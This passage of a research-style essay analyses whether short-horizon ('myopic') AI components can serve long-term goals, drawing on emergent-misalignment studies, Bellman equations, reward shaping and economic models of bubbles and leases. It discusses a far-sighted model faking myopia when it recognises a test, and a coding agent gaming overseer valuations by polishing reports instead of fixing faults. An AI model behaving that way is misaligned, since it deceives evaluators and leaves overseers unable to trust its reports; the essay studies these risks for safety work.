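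The damage may be avoidable too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that the misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping training earlier often prevented it. When they fine-tuned on medical data, early stopping kept the models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases.

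*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that bad behaviour spreads more to test questions that are closer to the training examples in the original model's internal activity, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning began. A developer who makes a myopic component by fine-tuning a general model should therefore worry about what that model was like beforehand as well as the new reward.

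### What tests could show

An obvious test is to offer a model later gains if it gives up a small immediate reward, disguise the offer in many ways, and see whether the model ever accepts. Accepting would be evidence that the model cares about the future, though the button game showed that it could have other reasons. A refusal would be much weaker evidence of myopia, because a far-sighted model that recognised the test would have good reason to take the immediate reward and look myopic.

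Wu and colleagues measured this in a way that avoids the problem. They froze the ordinary GPT-2's calculations at earlier tokens and trained a second model to use them only for the present prediction. The second model's error was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's error on the present prediction by roughly 0.02. This measures the trade-off directly, but it is an average, which would hide a rare but important trade. It also covers only preparation for later words in a text, not for events in the world.

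Researchers can also look for plans inside a model, but testing its parts one at a time can miss the ones that matter. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that replacing the output of any single attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) had no measurable effect on the rhyme. Replacing three together did almost nothing, but replacing five changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

Rhymes are also an easy case because researchers know which word to trace back from, whereas a hidden goal may never produce a word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a whole decision, such as a model's choice to make a particular suggestion, but few researchers have tried this. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning mechanisms differ between tasks, so a clear result on one task is weak evidence about another.

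Even a successful search would find the plan but not the reason for it. A better experiment would change the model's prediction of what will happen next year while holding fixed its prediction of what the overseer will approve today. If the model's suggestion then changed, that would show it was optimizing for next year's outcome itself, not just for approval. Researchers would first have to find the two predictions inside the model and separate them, which would be hard in Carlsmith's adviser because the overseer approves whatever looks likely to work next year.

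## How a short-sighted choice can serve a distant goal

If developers did manage to train a component that aims only for the reward for its present step, it could still do its part of a long job well, as long as that reward took account of where the step leads. Ngo's scores of 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three steps of a careful repair take account of this. They follow from an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, which also shows how accurate such scores need to be.

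### Choosing one step at a time

The *value* of a state, v(s), is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from there on. The Bellman equation relates it to the value of the next state:

v(s) = max [r + γv(s′)]

As before, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions available in s. If an action has several possible outcomes, v(s′) is an average over those outcomes.

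Take the coding agent again, with γ at 0.9, and let it patch the bug for 5 at any point. The values come from working backwards, starting with the bottom row:

| State | Patch now | Carry on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reported | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cause half traced | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Cause known | 5 | 10 | 10 |

An agent with a new bug report only has to compare 5 with 8.1. It doesn't need to plan the third step, because the 9 in the first row already accounts for that step.

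This works in general. Let an agent always take the step with the highest r + γv(s′), and call the states it passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The Bellman equation gives v(s₀) = r₀ + γv(s₁). It also gives v(s₁) = r₁ + γv(s₂), and substituting that into the first equation gives v(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²v(s₂). Repeating the substitution turns the right-hand side into r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the total reward G along the path the agent actually took. So the path earns v(s₀), and by definition no policy can expect more. (The leftover term γⁿv(sₙ) has to shrink to nothing, which it does if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded.)

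Computer scientists call this kind of choice *greedy*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, explains that greedy choice is normally short-sighted but is optimal in the long run when the agent judges each step by the true value function. If the agent has a value for each action instead of each state, it doesn't need to predict its next state.

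All the foresight is then in the value function, which somebody has to supply. Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires knowing how the world responds to every action and having enough computing power to use that knowledge. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and the chapter estimates that solving it would take thousands of years. The description of each state must also include everything about the past that affects the future. For the agent that writes easy tests, a description that records only "tests written" fails this condition, because good tests and useless ones then have the same value whatever numbers the value function assigns.

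In practice, developers estimate values from experience, for example by averaging the rewards that followed each state. Such an average depends on how the agent behaved. In the chapter's golf example, each stroke scores −1. A golfer who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6. For a golfer who also has a driver, it takes three strokes and the value is −3.

A greedy agent can keep making poor choices if its values were learned from a poor policy. If the estimates come from an agent that always patched unless it already knew the cause, they are 5, 5 and 10 instead of 8.1, 9 and 10. With a new bug report, carrying on looks worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent patches. It would correctly carry on if the cause were half traced, but it never reaches that state. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) describes the general case, in which an agent that is greedy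 with respect to an expert's values does at least as well as the expert, but may still be far from the best unless the expert was optimal.

Re-estimating the values helps. Once the agent carries on from the half-traced state, that state's value rises to 9, which makes carrying on look better from the start too. In this example the correction moves back one step per round, so a task with a thousand steps could take many rounds, and every round would depend on someone having seen how the task ends.

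### Reward shaping

Designers often have a rough idea of which states are good long before they have accurate values. Adding that idea to the reward is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If each touch earns 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, touching the ball every other step has a total discounted value of about 50 points, far more than a goal worth 10.

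Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 1 when the agent is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't, touching the ball now earns 0.99. Letting go a step later loses 1, or 0.99 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing. The bonuses cancel in the same way along any path and leave only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it has already started. The best policy therefore stays the same whatever potential the designer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows something more about the task.

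Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the agent's first guess at the values. A bad guess slows a far-sighted learner, but the learner can correct it through experience.

The theorem guarantees that shaping can't mislead an agent that counts the whole future, but a myopic component has no such protection. It maximizes only the sum for the present step, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the later bonuses that would cancel a mistake don't affect its choice. If the potential equals the true value function, the component still chooses well, because the best action scores 0 and every worse one scores less. For the coding agent, tracing the cause scores 0 + 8.1 − 8.1 = 0, and patching scores 5 − 8.1 = −3.1. But if the designer sets the potential to 0 everywhere, the myopic agent goes back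 to patching, while a far-sighted one is unaffected.

Even far-sighted agents lose some of the protection when a run has a fixed end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that stopping after H steps leaves an uncancelled term, γᴴΦ(s_H), so an agent may prefer to finish in a state that looks promising even if no reward will follow. *EvIL* (2024) fixes this by calculating the last bonus as if the agent had returned to its starting state, which makes the terms cancel again. This fix doesn't help a one-step component, because the uncancelled term is its only incentive to reach one state rather than another.

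### What a wrong valuation costs

A myopic component therefore needs good values, and there is a standard result on how good. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e in any state. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that a greedy agent then falls short of the best possible total reward by at most

2γe/(1 − γ)

A greedy agent picks a worse action only if it looks at least as good as the best one. The estimate can be too high by at most e for the state after the worse action and too low by at most e for the state after the best one. Both states are one step away, so the loss from this mistake is at most 2γe. The agent can then make another mistake in the next state, so if L is the largest total loss from any state, L is at most 2γe + γL. Solving for L gives the bound.

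With e at 1, the bound is 18 when γ is 0.9, 198 when γ is 0.99 and 1,998 when γ is 0.999. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. An error of just 1% of that total then gives a bound of 198, which is useless as a guarantee because no loss can exceed 100. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 would require estimates accurate to about one part in 2,000 of the highest possible total.

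An agent can lose the full amount. For example, a coding agent might spend each day either fixing a fault, worth 1.98, or polishing its progress report, worth nothing. With γ at 0.99 per day, fixing a fault every day is worth 1.98/0.01 = 198, so the project's true value is 198 whatever the agent did the day before. An overseer slightly swayed by appearances might value the project at 199 after a polished report and 197 after a fix.

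- Fixing scores 1.98 + 0.99 × 197 = 197.01.
- Polishing scores 0 + 0.99 × 199 = 197.01.

That is a tie, and the slightest extra error makes the agent polish reports every day and earn nothing instead of 198. The overseer's estimates were off by only about half a percent.

This is a worst case, because the error favours the same useless action every day. Errors that favoured different actions on different days would usually do less harm. But an overseer could very plausibly have a consistent bias towards whatever looks good, and training on the overseer's scores will reward an agent for finding it.

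The obvious ways to shrink the bound don't help much. Lowering γ makes distant goals count for almost nothing. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 that is a hundred steps away adds less than 0.003 to the present value. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted value can mean never reaching the goal. Letting the component search k steps ahead before it consults the estimate multiplies the bound by γ^(k − 1). With γ at 0.99 and e at 1, ten steps of search lower the bound from 198 to 181. A hundred steps lower it to 73, but a component that searches that far ahead isn't very myopic.

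Nobody can measure e directly, because that would require knowing the true values. But developers can check whether the estimates agree with each other by putting them into both sides of the Bellman equation. If the largest gap between the two sides is d, then e is at most d/(1 − γ). Estimates that are nearly consistent from one step to the next can therefore still be badly wrong about the project's long-term outcome. With γ at 0.99, for example, a largest gap of only 0.01 is compatible with an error of 1, and so with a loss of 198.

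### Timber and the right to sell

The shaping bonus has the form of a trade, as if the agent bought its current state for Φ(s), collected the reward r, and sold the next state for Φ(s′) one step later. In a market, an asset's price can serve as the potential.

Suppose a plantation will yield timber worth 100 in 20 years and nothing before that. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year (a γ of about 0.952), the plantation is worth 100/1.05²⁰ = 37.7 today and will be worth 100/1.05¹⁹ = 39.6 next year. If planting costs 30, a landowner who is leaving in a year can plant now and sell for 39.6. That sale is worth 37.7 in today's money, so the landowner gains 7.7, the same as one who stays for the harvest. The buyer can also plan to sell after a year, because the plantation will then be worth 41.6. Twenty owners in a row could raise the trees this way, with none of them looking more than a year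 ahead.

If the landowner can't sell the plantation, they spend 30 and get nothing back within the year, so nobody with a one-year horizon plants. Trees that are already growing are at risk too. At 15 years old they would fetch 78.4 standing, or perhaps 60 felled for pulp, so an owner with the same horizon leaves them standing if the plantation can be sold, but cuts them down if only the logs can.

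For this to work, someone has to own the future payoff. A planter can sell the timber but not the cleaner air the trees give a nearby town, so the cleaner air does nothing to encourage planting. Owners also have to expect a next buyer. If everyone expects the market to close in ten years, the owner in the tenth year won't pay for a harvest in the twentieth. The owner in the ninth year then won't pay for it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the harvest adds nothing to today's price.

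Above all, the price has to track fundamental value, because the planter gains from anything that raises next year's price. If buyers can't tell healthy saplings from cheap ones that will die at ten years old, planting the cheap ones is more profitable. Even when nobody cheats, prices can stop reflecting payoffs if buyers mainly follow what other buyers do.

The developer of a myopic component can easily meet the first two conditions by giving the component credit for the state it leaves behind and having a person or model value that state at every step. An overseer's approval could play the role that price plays in a market. Making these valuations accurate is harder than it is in a market, because a buyer who overpays for a plantation loses money, while a person or model that overrates a component's work usually loses nothing.

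### Payoffs a century away

Real buyers might not behave like the ones in the timber example. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, £100 due in a century is worth only 76p today, which buyers could easily ignore. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) found a way to check whether house buyers ignore such distant value.

In England and Wales, people can buy a flat outright (a *freehold*) or buy the use of it for a fixed number of years (a *leasehold*), often 99, 125 or 999. Leaseholders pay nearly the whole cost up front and can sell the years they have left. When the lease runs out, the flat goes back to the freeholder. The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on identical flats is therefore what buyers will pay today for the rent from year 100 onwards.

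Giglio and colleagues used records of almost 1.4 million sales of flats between 2004 and 2013. They compared flats sold in the same month and the same small postcode area, and adjusted for size, age, condition and number of rooms.

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | about 16% lower |
| 100–124 | 10% lower |
| 125–149 | 8% lower |
| 150–300 | 3% lower |
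| 700 or more | no difference |

In about 380,000 private sales in Singapore, leases with 96–100 years left sold for 11.8% less than freeholds, and those with 71–85 years left sold for 24% less.

Nobody buying one of these flats will live to see a 100-year lease expire, but the expiry still affects them through the resale price. Suppose someone buys a flat with 105 years left on its lease and sells it ten years later, and the flat would be worth £300,000 as a freehold. If house prices stay the same, the discount from the freehold price grows from 10% to 16% over those ten years, and the owner loses £18,000 because of an event that is still 95 years away.

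Rents on 29,000 London flats did not differ systematically by lease length, so tenants apparently didn't think flats on shorter leases were worse. Those flats didn't take consistently longer to sell either. Mortgages become hard to get once a lease falls below about 60 years, but that can't explain much of a discount on a lease with 200 years left.

The discounts are much larger than a constant discount rate would produce. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, a lease of T years should sell for less than a freehold by the fraction

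e^(−(r − g)T)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the valuation error. Giglio and colleagues put the return on housing at 6.5% a year and rent growth at 0.7%, which implies a discount of 0.3% on a 100-year lease. The actual figure was 10–15%. They conclude that households discount payments more than a century away at under 2.6% a year, although housing as a whole earns far more than that. So the market doesn't seem to apply one fixed discount factor to every year, as the formula for G does.

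Some of the discount may reflect buyers' fear of a dispute with the freeholder over extending a shorter lease. Leaseholders in England and Wales can usually demand an extra 90 years for a fee. Tribunals can set the fee, on terms that have tended to favour leaseholders, but going to one can cost tens of thousands of pounds. It is also hard to say whether 10–15% is the right discount. When the researchers asked informally, some valuers expected smaller discounts than the data showed and some homebuyers expected larger ones. The sales clearly show that prices respond to very distant payoffs, but they don't show how accurately, and the error bound depends on that accuracy.

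They also can't show that buyers are thinking of resale. Someone might pay extra for a freehold to leave it to their grandchildren, which would be ordinary long-sightedness.

### Why people without children pay for schools

Local schools offer a better test of the resale explanation. Only about a third of American households have children in public schools, yet the others often support spending on them. In their 2009 paper *Why Do Households Without Children Support Local Public Schools?*, the economists Christian Hilber and Christopher Mayer argued that house prices are part of the reason. Good schools attract buyers, so homeowners who never use the schools still benefit when they sell.

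This should work only where demand for houses raises their price. If a town has plenty of empty land, builders can meet the demand with more houses. Hilber and Mayer found that after a shock to school spending in Massachusetts, house prices moved more in towns with little undeveloped land, and that those towns spent more on schools. Across school districts in 46 states, spending per pupil was higher where more of the land was developed. The pattern held only in districts where the typical resident owned their home, which fits the timber example, since tenants have nothing to sell. It was stronger in districts with more elderly residents, who don't use the schools and on average expect to leave their homes sooner.

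This is mostly a correlation, and built-up districts differ from others in many ways. But the simplest rival explanation, that elderly people care about other people's children, doesn't account for why support for schools would depend on how much land is left to build on.

House prices also reflect the cost of schools. Harvard Magazine's *Optimizing Public-School Spending* describes a later study by Blair and colleagues that focused on states where courts had ordered changes to school funding. It found that house prices fell when property taxes rose and school spending stayed the same. Homeowners who plan to sell therefore have a reason to support useful spending and oppose wasteful spending, as long as buyers can tell the two apart. If buyers judge a school by its new building, homeowners gain from the building regardless of how much pupils learn there.

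## When choices that are right each period go wrong in the long run

Home buyers can misjudge a school and overseers can misjudge a project, but the distant future can turn out badly even without such mistakes. In the 1950s, the economists Edmond Malinvaud and Paul Samuelson showed that this can happen in an economy with none of the textbook market failures, where everyone forecasts the next period perfectly and makes the best choice given that forecast. Mukul Majumdar and Tapan Mitra recount this result in a 1991 survey for the journal of the Finnish economic association, Taloustieteellinen yhdistys.

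### A village that plants too much

The usual setting is a model of *overlapping generations*. Each person lives for two periods, first young and then old. A new generation arrives every period, and there is no last period.

In a simple model village, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Grain rots in storage, so the only way to save is to plant it and take a share of the next harvest. All figures here are per young villager. Planting k sacks yields 72k^(1/4) sacks. With that formula, under competition, the people who planted the grain get a quarter of the harvest and the young get three quarters as wages. The young save half their wages, and the population doesn't grow.

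The village settles at planting 81 sacks per period. The harvest is 216 sacks, of which the young earn 162, eat 81 and plant 81. When they are old, they get back 54. They lose a third of their savings, an interest rate of −33%, but they would have nothing in old age if they didn't plant.

| Planted each period | Harvest | Eaten | Extra harvest from one more sack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 144 | 128 | 2.25 |
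| 47 | 189 | 142 | 1.00 |
| 81 | 216 | 135 | 0.67 |

Planting 81 sacks maximises profit in every period. At an interest rate of −33%, a sack next period is worth 1.5 sacks now, so the 0.67 of a sack that planting one more adds to the harvest is worth exactly the sack planted.

But the village could plant 47 sacks instead of 81. It would then eat 169 this period instead of 135, and 142 in every later period. The young could still eat 81, and the old would get 88 this period and 61 in every later one, instead of 54. Every generation would be better off, so planting 81 is *inefficient*, which means some people could gain without anyone losing. No villager can achieve this alone, because someone who plants less has less in old age.

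If the village had a known last day, the waste would be obvious, because 81 sacks of seed would be in the ground with nobody left to harvest them. Without a last day, each generation passes the excess on to the next and never has to account for it.

Malinvaud's remedy was an extra requirement, the *transversality condition*. Let pₜ be the price today of a sack delivered t periods from now, and kₜ the amount planted then. The condition is that

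pₜkₜ → 0 as t → ∞

At 81 sacks, pₜ is 1.5ᵗ, so the seed planted ten periods from now is worth about 4,700 of today's sacks, and the value keeps growing in later periods. At 16 sacks, the seed planted ten periods from now is worth only 0.005 of a sack today, and the condition holds. The villagers eat less than they would at 47 sacks, but the outcome is efficient because someone would have to eat less to build up the larger stock of seed.

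The leftover term in the derivation from the Bellman equation had to shrink to nothing for the same reason.

### How a worthless token can help

Suppose the old villagers have a painted stone that nobody has any use for. The young buy it with part of their savings, expecting to sell it when they are old. Once the amounts stop changing, they save about 71 sacks, plant 47 and spend 24 on the stone, which they later sell for 24. The interest rate is now 0%. They eat 71 sacks when young and 71 when old, which they prefer to the 81 and 54 they would eat without the stone.

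The stone never pays anything, so its fundamental value is zero and its whole price is a bubble. Economists call this a *rational bubble* because every buyer correctly predicts the resale price. The bubble helps the village by drawing savings away from planting that wasn't worth doing. Samuelson had shown that useless money can hold its value this way. *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) worked out when this happens in an economy that also has productive capital.

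Since the stone pays no income, people will hold it only if its price rises as fast as other savings grow, so the bubble must grow at the rate of interest. The economy can sustain that forever only if its interest rate without the bubble would be below its growth rate. Our village meets this condition, with interest at −33% and growth at 0%.

If the villagers saved only a fifth of their wages, they would plant about 24 sacks and interest would be 67% per period. A stone that sold for one sack would have to sell for 1.67 next period, then 2.78, and after seven periods for almost 36, more than the young save in total. Nobody could buy it at that price, so the buyer before would not want it either, and the same reasoning carried back to the first period makes the stone worthless from the start, as with the plantation whose market was due to close. In a growing economy, the interest rate above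 which a bubble cannot last rises from zero to the growth rate. With growth at 2% a year and interest at 5%, a bubble worth 1% of national income would exceed all of it within 159 years. With interest at 1%, the bubble would shrink relative to income.

The stream of newcomers is also essential. In a 1982 paper, Tirole had shown that when a fixed, finite number of traders live forever, every asset must sell at its fundamental value, even if the traders have different information. Reselling an asset within a fixed group only moves money between its members, so they can't all profit from paying more than the asset itself will pay out. When new people keep arriving, there is always someone else to sell to.

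Tirole also warned that creating bubbles may use up resources. For example, once a painted stone is worth 24 sacks, villagers have a reason to spend their days looking for paint.

### Many paths that look right

The stone helps only if people agree on a price for it, and short-sighted trading doesn't determine that price. If the village is planting 81 sacks when the stone appears, the right starting price is 27. The price then gradually falls to 24, and planting stays near 47 sacks. If the price starts at 24 instead, the stone loses its value over the generations and the village gradually returns to planting too much.

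If the stone's price instead starts at 30 sacks, it goes to 28, 30, 34 and 44 in the following periods. Each generation earns as much on the stone as on seed, and each sale brings the expected price. But to keep matching the return on seed, the next price would have to be 80, and by then the young save only 58. The village has also been planting less and less, so wages have fallen. A buyer who looked only one period ahead would have found nothing wrong until the end.

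This is a version of the *Hahn problem*, which the economist Frank Hahn described in the 1960s for economies with several kinds of capital. Suppose one kind of machine is overpriced. It earns little for what it costs, so people will hold it only if its price keeps rising. The rising price encourages firms to build more of these machines, which lowers the earnings of each, so the price has to rise even faster. Every short-run forecast comes true, but the economy ends up with too many of the wrong machines. Only one set of starting prices leads to a sustainable path, and finding it requires working out where the other paths eventually lead.

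Institutional rules can sometimes determine the path. Tirole found that requiring people to hold even a tiny reserve of the useless asset leads to a path on which the asset keeps its value relative to the economy. The plantation in the timber example needs no such rule, because the price in the last year has to match the harvest and every earlier price follows from that.

AI valuations could go wrong in the same way. The coding agent from the earlier example can fix a fault or polish its progress report each day, on a project worth 198, with γ at 0.99. Suppose an overseer values the polished project at 199 today, 201 tomorrow, 203 the day after, and so on, dividing by 0.99 each day. Polishing beats fixing every day, and comparing adjacent valuations would reveal no error because each agrees perfectly with the next. The earlier guarantee that small gaps between steps mean small errors holds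 only when valuations can't grow without limit.

A simple cap at 198 would prevent the spiral here, because no project of this kind can be worth more than that. Even a cap of 1,000 would end it after 160 days. A developer who fixes γ below 1 and knows the largest possible reward can always calculate such a cap. No such cap can be calculated for an economy, because the market sets the interest rate, which may be lower than the growth rate.

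### What agents who come and go can check

An arrangement other than a market might find the right path. The economist Leonid Hurwicz studied *mechanisms*, which are rules for exchanging messages and settling on an allocation. In a *decentralised* mechanism, people know only their own circumstances and the messages they receive. Across time, this means nobody alive now knows the tastes and technology of people who will live in fifty years.

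Hurwicz and Majumdar (2015), in *Optimal Intertemporal Allocation Mechanisms and Decentralization of Decisions*, first published in 1988, assumed an unbounded planning horizon and infinitely many agents. Their main results suggest that mechanisms decentralised over time cannot reach an optimum. The village gives some idea of the difficulty, since each generation can check whether its own planting maximises profit, but none lives long enough to check the transversality condition.

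Hurwicz and Weinberger (2015), in *A Necessary Condition for Decentralization and an Application to Intertemporal Allocation*, first published in 1990, studied a simple model of production and consumption over time. They showed that a decentralised process can reach the optimum in that model, but not if it is also *evolutionary* and uses either a finite number of checks or messages with a finite number of dimensions. In an evolutionary process, people carry out a decision once those now alive have checked their own conditions, without waiting for future people to agree. Practically all real decisions are made this way. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz (2018) named an infinite horizon, along with pollution, as a case where messages with a finite number of dimensions may not be enough for any decentralised mechanism.

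A value function doesn't solve this problem, because in these models some of the knowledge needed to calculate it belongs to people who haven't arrived yet.

Under other assumptions, the results are more encouraging:

- Bala, Majumdar and Mitra (2015), in *Decentralized Evolutionary Mechanisms for Intertemporal Economies*, a paper Bala and colleagues first published in 1991, assumed a single good, one producer and one consumer in each period, and conditions that stay the same forever. They built an evolutionary mechanism in which people keep revising their plans. Its outcome is efficient and gives the highest possible long-run average utility. That average is a forgiving standard, since a miserable first century doesn't lower it.
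- Brock and Majumdar (2015), in *On Characterizing Optimal Competitive Programs in Terms of Decentralizable Conditions*, first published in 1988, allowed several sectors and a basic input such as labour. They judged paths by the *overtaking criterion*, which compares running totals of utility without discounting. In place of the transversality condition, they compare the capital stock with a fixed benchmark, the "golden rule" stock. In our village that is 47 sacks, so a generation planting 81 would have something to compare its own stock with, provided somebody had told it the benchmark.
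- Dasgupta and Mitra (1999), in *Optimal and Competitive Programs in Reachable Multi Sector Models*, found that competitive paths are optimal if the technology meets a "reachability" condition, which concerns the stocks an economy can get to from where it starts. They also gave an example where the condition fails and some competitive paths are not optimal.

The impossibility result weakens when the future resembles the present or when each generation inherits a reliable benchmark, so it doesn't apply to short-sighted agents in general. Unlike the villagers, AI developers can also use a coordinator that lasts for the whole project and checks things that no single component is around to see, although much of the system's foresight would then be in the coordinator.

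### Land as an anchor

Most economies have assets that, unlike painted stones, produce income. Suppose the village also has an orchard that yields one sack of fruit per period forever. Interest can't stay at zero or below, because the orchard's endless income would then have an infinite present value and nobody could afford it. The orchard sells for about 25 sacks, the villagers plant about 45, and interest settles near 4%. The orchard fixes the overplanting as the stone did, but its price is backed by the fruit it yields.

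The economist Bennett McCallum argued in 1987 that land prevents overaccumulation in general. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover*, agree that this holds when growth is *balanced*, meaning that land rents and the rest of the economy grow at the same rate. The price of land then rises at the economy's growth rate, and the owner also collects rent, so the return on land must exceed the growth rate, which rules out both overaccumulation and bubbles.

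But rents may not keep up. Productivity may rise faster in software than in farming, for example. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, showed that a bubble is then sometimes unavoidable. Let G be the economy's growth factor (1.03 for growth of 3%), G_d the growth factor of rents or dividends, and R the interest factor the economy would have if nobody traded the asset. The condition is

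R < G_d < G

Suppose land sold at its fundamental value. Its price would grow only as fast as rents, so the price would become tiny relative to the economy, and interest would fall towards R. But if interest is below the growth rate of rents, the present value of all future rents is infinite, which contradicts land having a finite price. The price must therefore include a bubble, and the bubble never becomes negligible.

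In one of their simple models, the young earn 100 today, and their earnings grow by 3% each period. They spend half their earnings on land, and the old have no income except from land. Land therefore costs 50 today, whatever its rent. The current rent is 1.

- If rent also grows by 3%, the land's fundamental value is 50 and there is no bubble.
- If rent grows by 1%, the fundamental value is only about 32, and the other 18 is a bubble. After 100 periods, the bubble makes up 87% of the price.

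The price today is the same in both cases, so buyers can't tell from it how much the land will pay. If there were several plots, buyers could compare them, but the bubble could be attached to any of them, or to something other than land. Hirano and Toda show that a government could take over part of the bubble by borrowing and forever repaying old debt with new debt.

A bubble in these models is also a permanent overvaluation, unlike the bubbles people usually have in mind, which end in a crash.

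Tirole claimed a version of this necessity result in 1985, for an economy with capital and constant rents. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (Pham and Toda, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose an economy starts with very little capital and an asset whose dividends are large by comparison. The young put so much of their savings into the asset that they invest less in capital. Wages fall, the next generation saves less, and capital per person shrinks towards zero. Pham and Toda compare this to Spain in the 16th and 17th centuries, when silver from the Americas paid for imports and domestic manufacturing declined. Tirole assumed that the interest rate would return to its normal level as the asset's price became small relative to the economy. In the counterexample, capital disappears as well, and the interest rate rises without limit.

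Pham and Toda restored the claim by also assuming that initial capital is large enough and dividends are small enough. Their correction doesn't affect Tirole's results on pure bubbles such as the painted stone. But the counterexample is worrying for anyone who hopes that accurate prices are enough for good long-run outcomes. The asset sells at its fundamental value throughout, and the path satisfies the transversality condition because the present value of the shrinking capital stock goes to zero. Efficiency only means that later generations couldn't be richer without a sacrifice by earlier ones, so they may still do badly.

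Land can also fail to prevent inefficiency. Hirano and Toda (2026) consider an economy where labour productivity grows faster than land productivity and producers can substitute other inputs for land fairly easily. They cite real estate estimates that support the second assumption. Suppose the economy grows by 44% per generation while rents and land prices grow by 20%. If rent is 10% of the price, the return on land is 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, or 32%. That is below the growth rate, so the economy is inefficient. Rent would have to be at least 20% of the price to bring the return up to 44%. The inefficient outcome can arise when old people have enough other income that the young don't need to save much. The same kind of economy may also have an efficient path, with a bubble in land, and nothing in the model determines which path people end up on.

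Hirano and Toda prove that every possible path is efficient and free of bubbles if land always earns at least some fixed share of output and people's other income doesn't outgrow production. An anchor therefore has to grow with the system it anchors. In a system of AI components, the anchor might be the finished projects whose real results people have measured. If the system takes on more work while people keep measuring the same few projects, components' scores could come to depend mostly on other scores.

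## What laboratory markets of short-horizon traders show

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets what the asset pays, so anyone can calculate its fundamental value. Researchers can therefore change how far ahead traders look, keep the asset the same, and measure how far prices differ from that value. It is harder to tell whether a high price in a real market was a bubble, because nobody knows exactly what the asset will pay.

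The classic design comes from a 1988 experiment by Smith, Suchanek and Williams. Participants trade an asset that pays a dividend each period for a fixed number of periods and then expires. If the average dividend is 10 and there are 15 periods, a share is worth 150 at the start and 10 less after each payment. *Cash Inflow and Trading Horizon in Asset Markets* (Razen, Huber and Kirchler, 2016) describes how prices in such markets often stay roughly level while the value of the remaining dividends falls, then crash in the second half. These bubbles form even though participants can hold their shares to the end and collect every dividend, so bubbles don't require short horizons.

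Confusion may explain some of this, because most assets people know don't lose value on a schedule. Kirchler and colleagues found that the bubble disappeared when they described the asset as stock in a gold mine that was running out. But bubbles also occur when the value never changes. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 markets with human traders in which a share was always worth 14, and the average price typically differed from 14 by about 21.

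### Traders who leave before the payoff

Hirota and Sunder (2007), in *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors*, tested what happens when traders can't wait for the payoff. Shares paid a single dividend at the end of their life. In some sessions, investors could hold their shares until then. In others, the dividend was due after period 30, but participants had signed up for two to three hours and could tell that the session would stop well before period 30. When it stopped, investors received the average forecast of the next period's price for each share. A separate group of participants made the forecasts and was paid for accuracy.

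When investors could collect the dividend, prices converged to fundamental value. These investors could use *backward induction*, reasoning from the end, as the plantation buyers did in the timber example. At zero interest, a share that will pay 200 after the last period is worth 200 in every earlier period.

When investors had to leave early, their payoff depended on the predictors' forecast. The forecast depended on the trading price, which depended on what investors thought the predictors would say. The dividend was not part of this loop. Investors switched to *forward induction*, using recent prices to guess the next ones, and prices could settle at or drift to almost any level. In one session, the forecast stayed around 83 almost the whole time. In another, the experimenters paid participants an average of $138 for three hours, and they changed the payment rule for later short-horizon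 sessions.

One long-horizon session also had a bubble, in which shares that could pay at most 300 traded at 320. Hirota and Sunder suspect that some participants had misunderstood the asset. One of them later sold shares for 1, having forgotten about the final dividend.

The predictors were in much the same position as a model trained to predict other overseers' ratings. They could predict the price perfectly even if it was unrelated to the dividend.

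*Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared investors who collected dividends with speculators who could profit only by reselling. Prices were further from fundamental value when only speculators were present, and the error grew with the number of times the asset still had to change hands. An earlier version, *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (2015), kept the asset's life the same and shortened the investors' horizons, which also increased the error. In the timber example, twenty owners in a row did as well as one, but with real people each extra sale seems to make the price less reliable. This suggests that long tasks may also suffer when they pass through many short-horizon components.

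Speculation pushed prices too high when cash in the market was plentiful and too low when it was scarce, although the asset paid the same in both cases.

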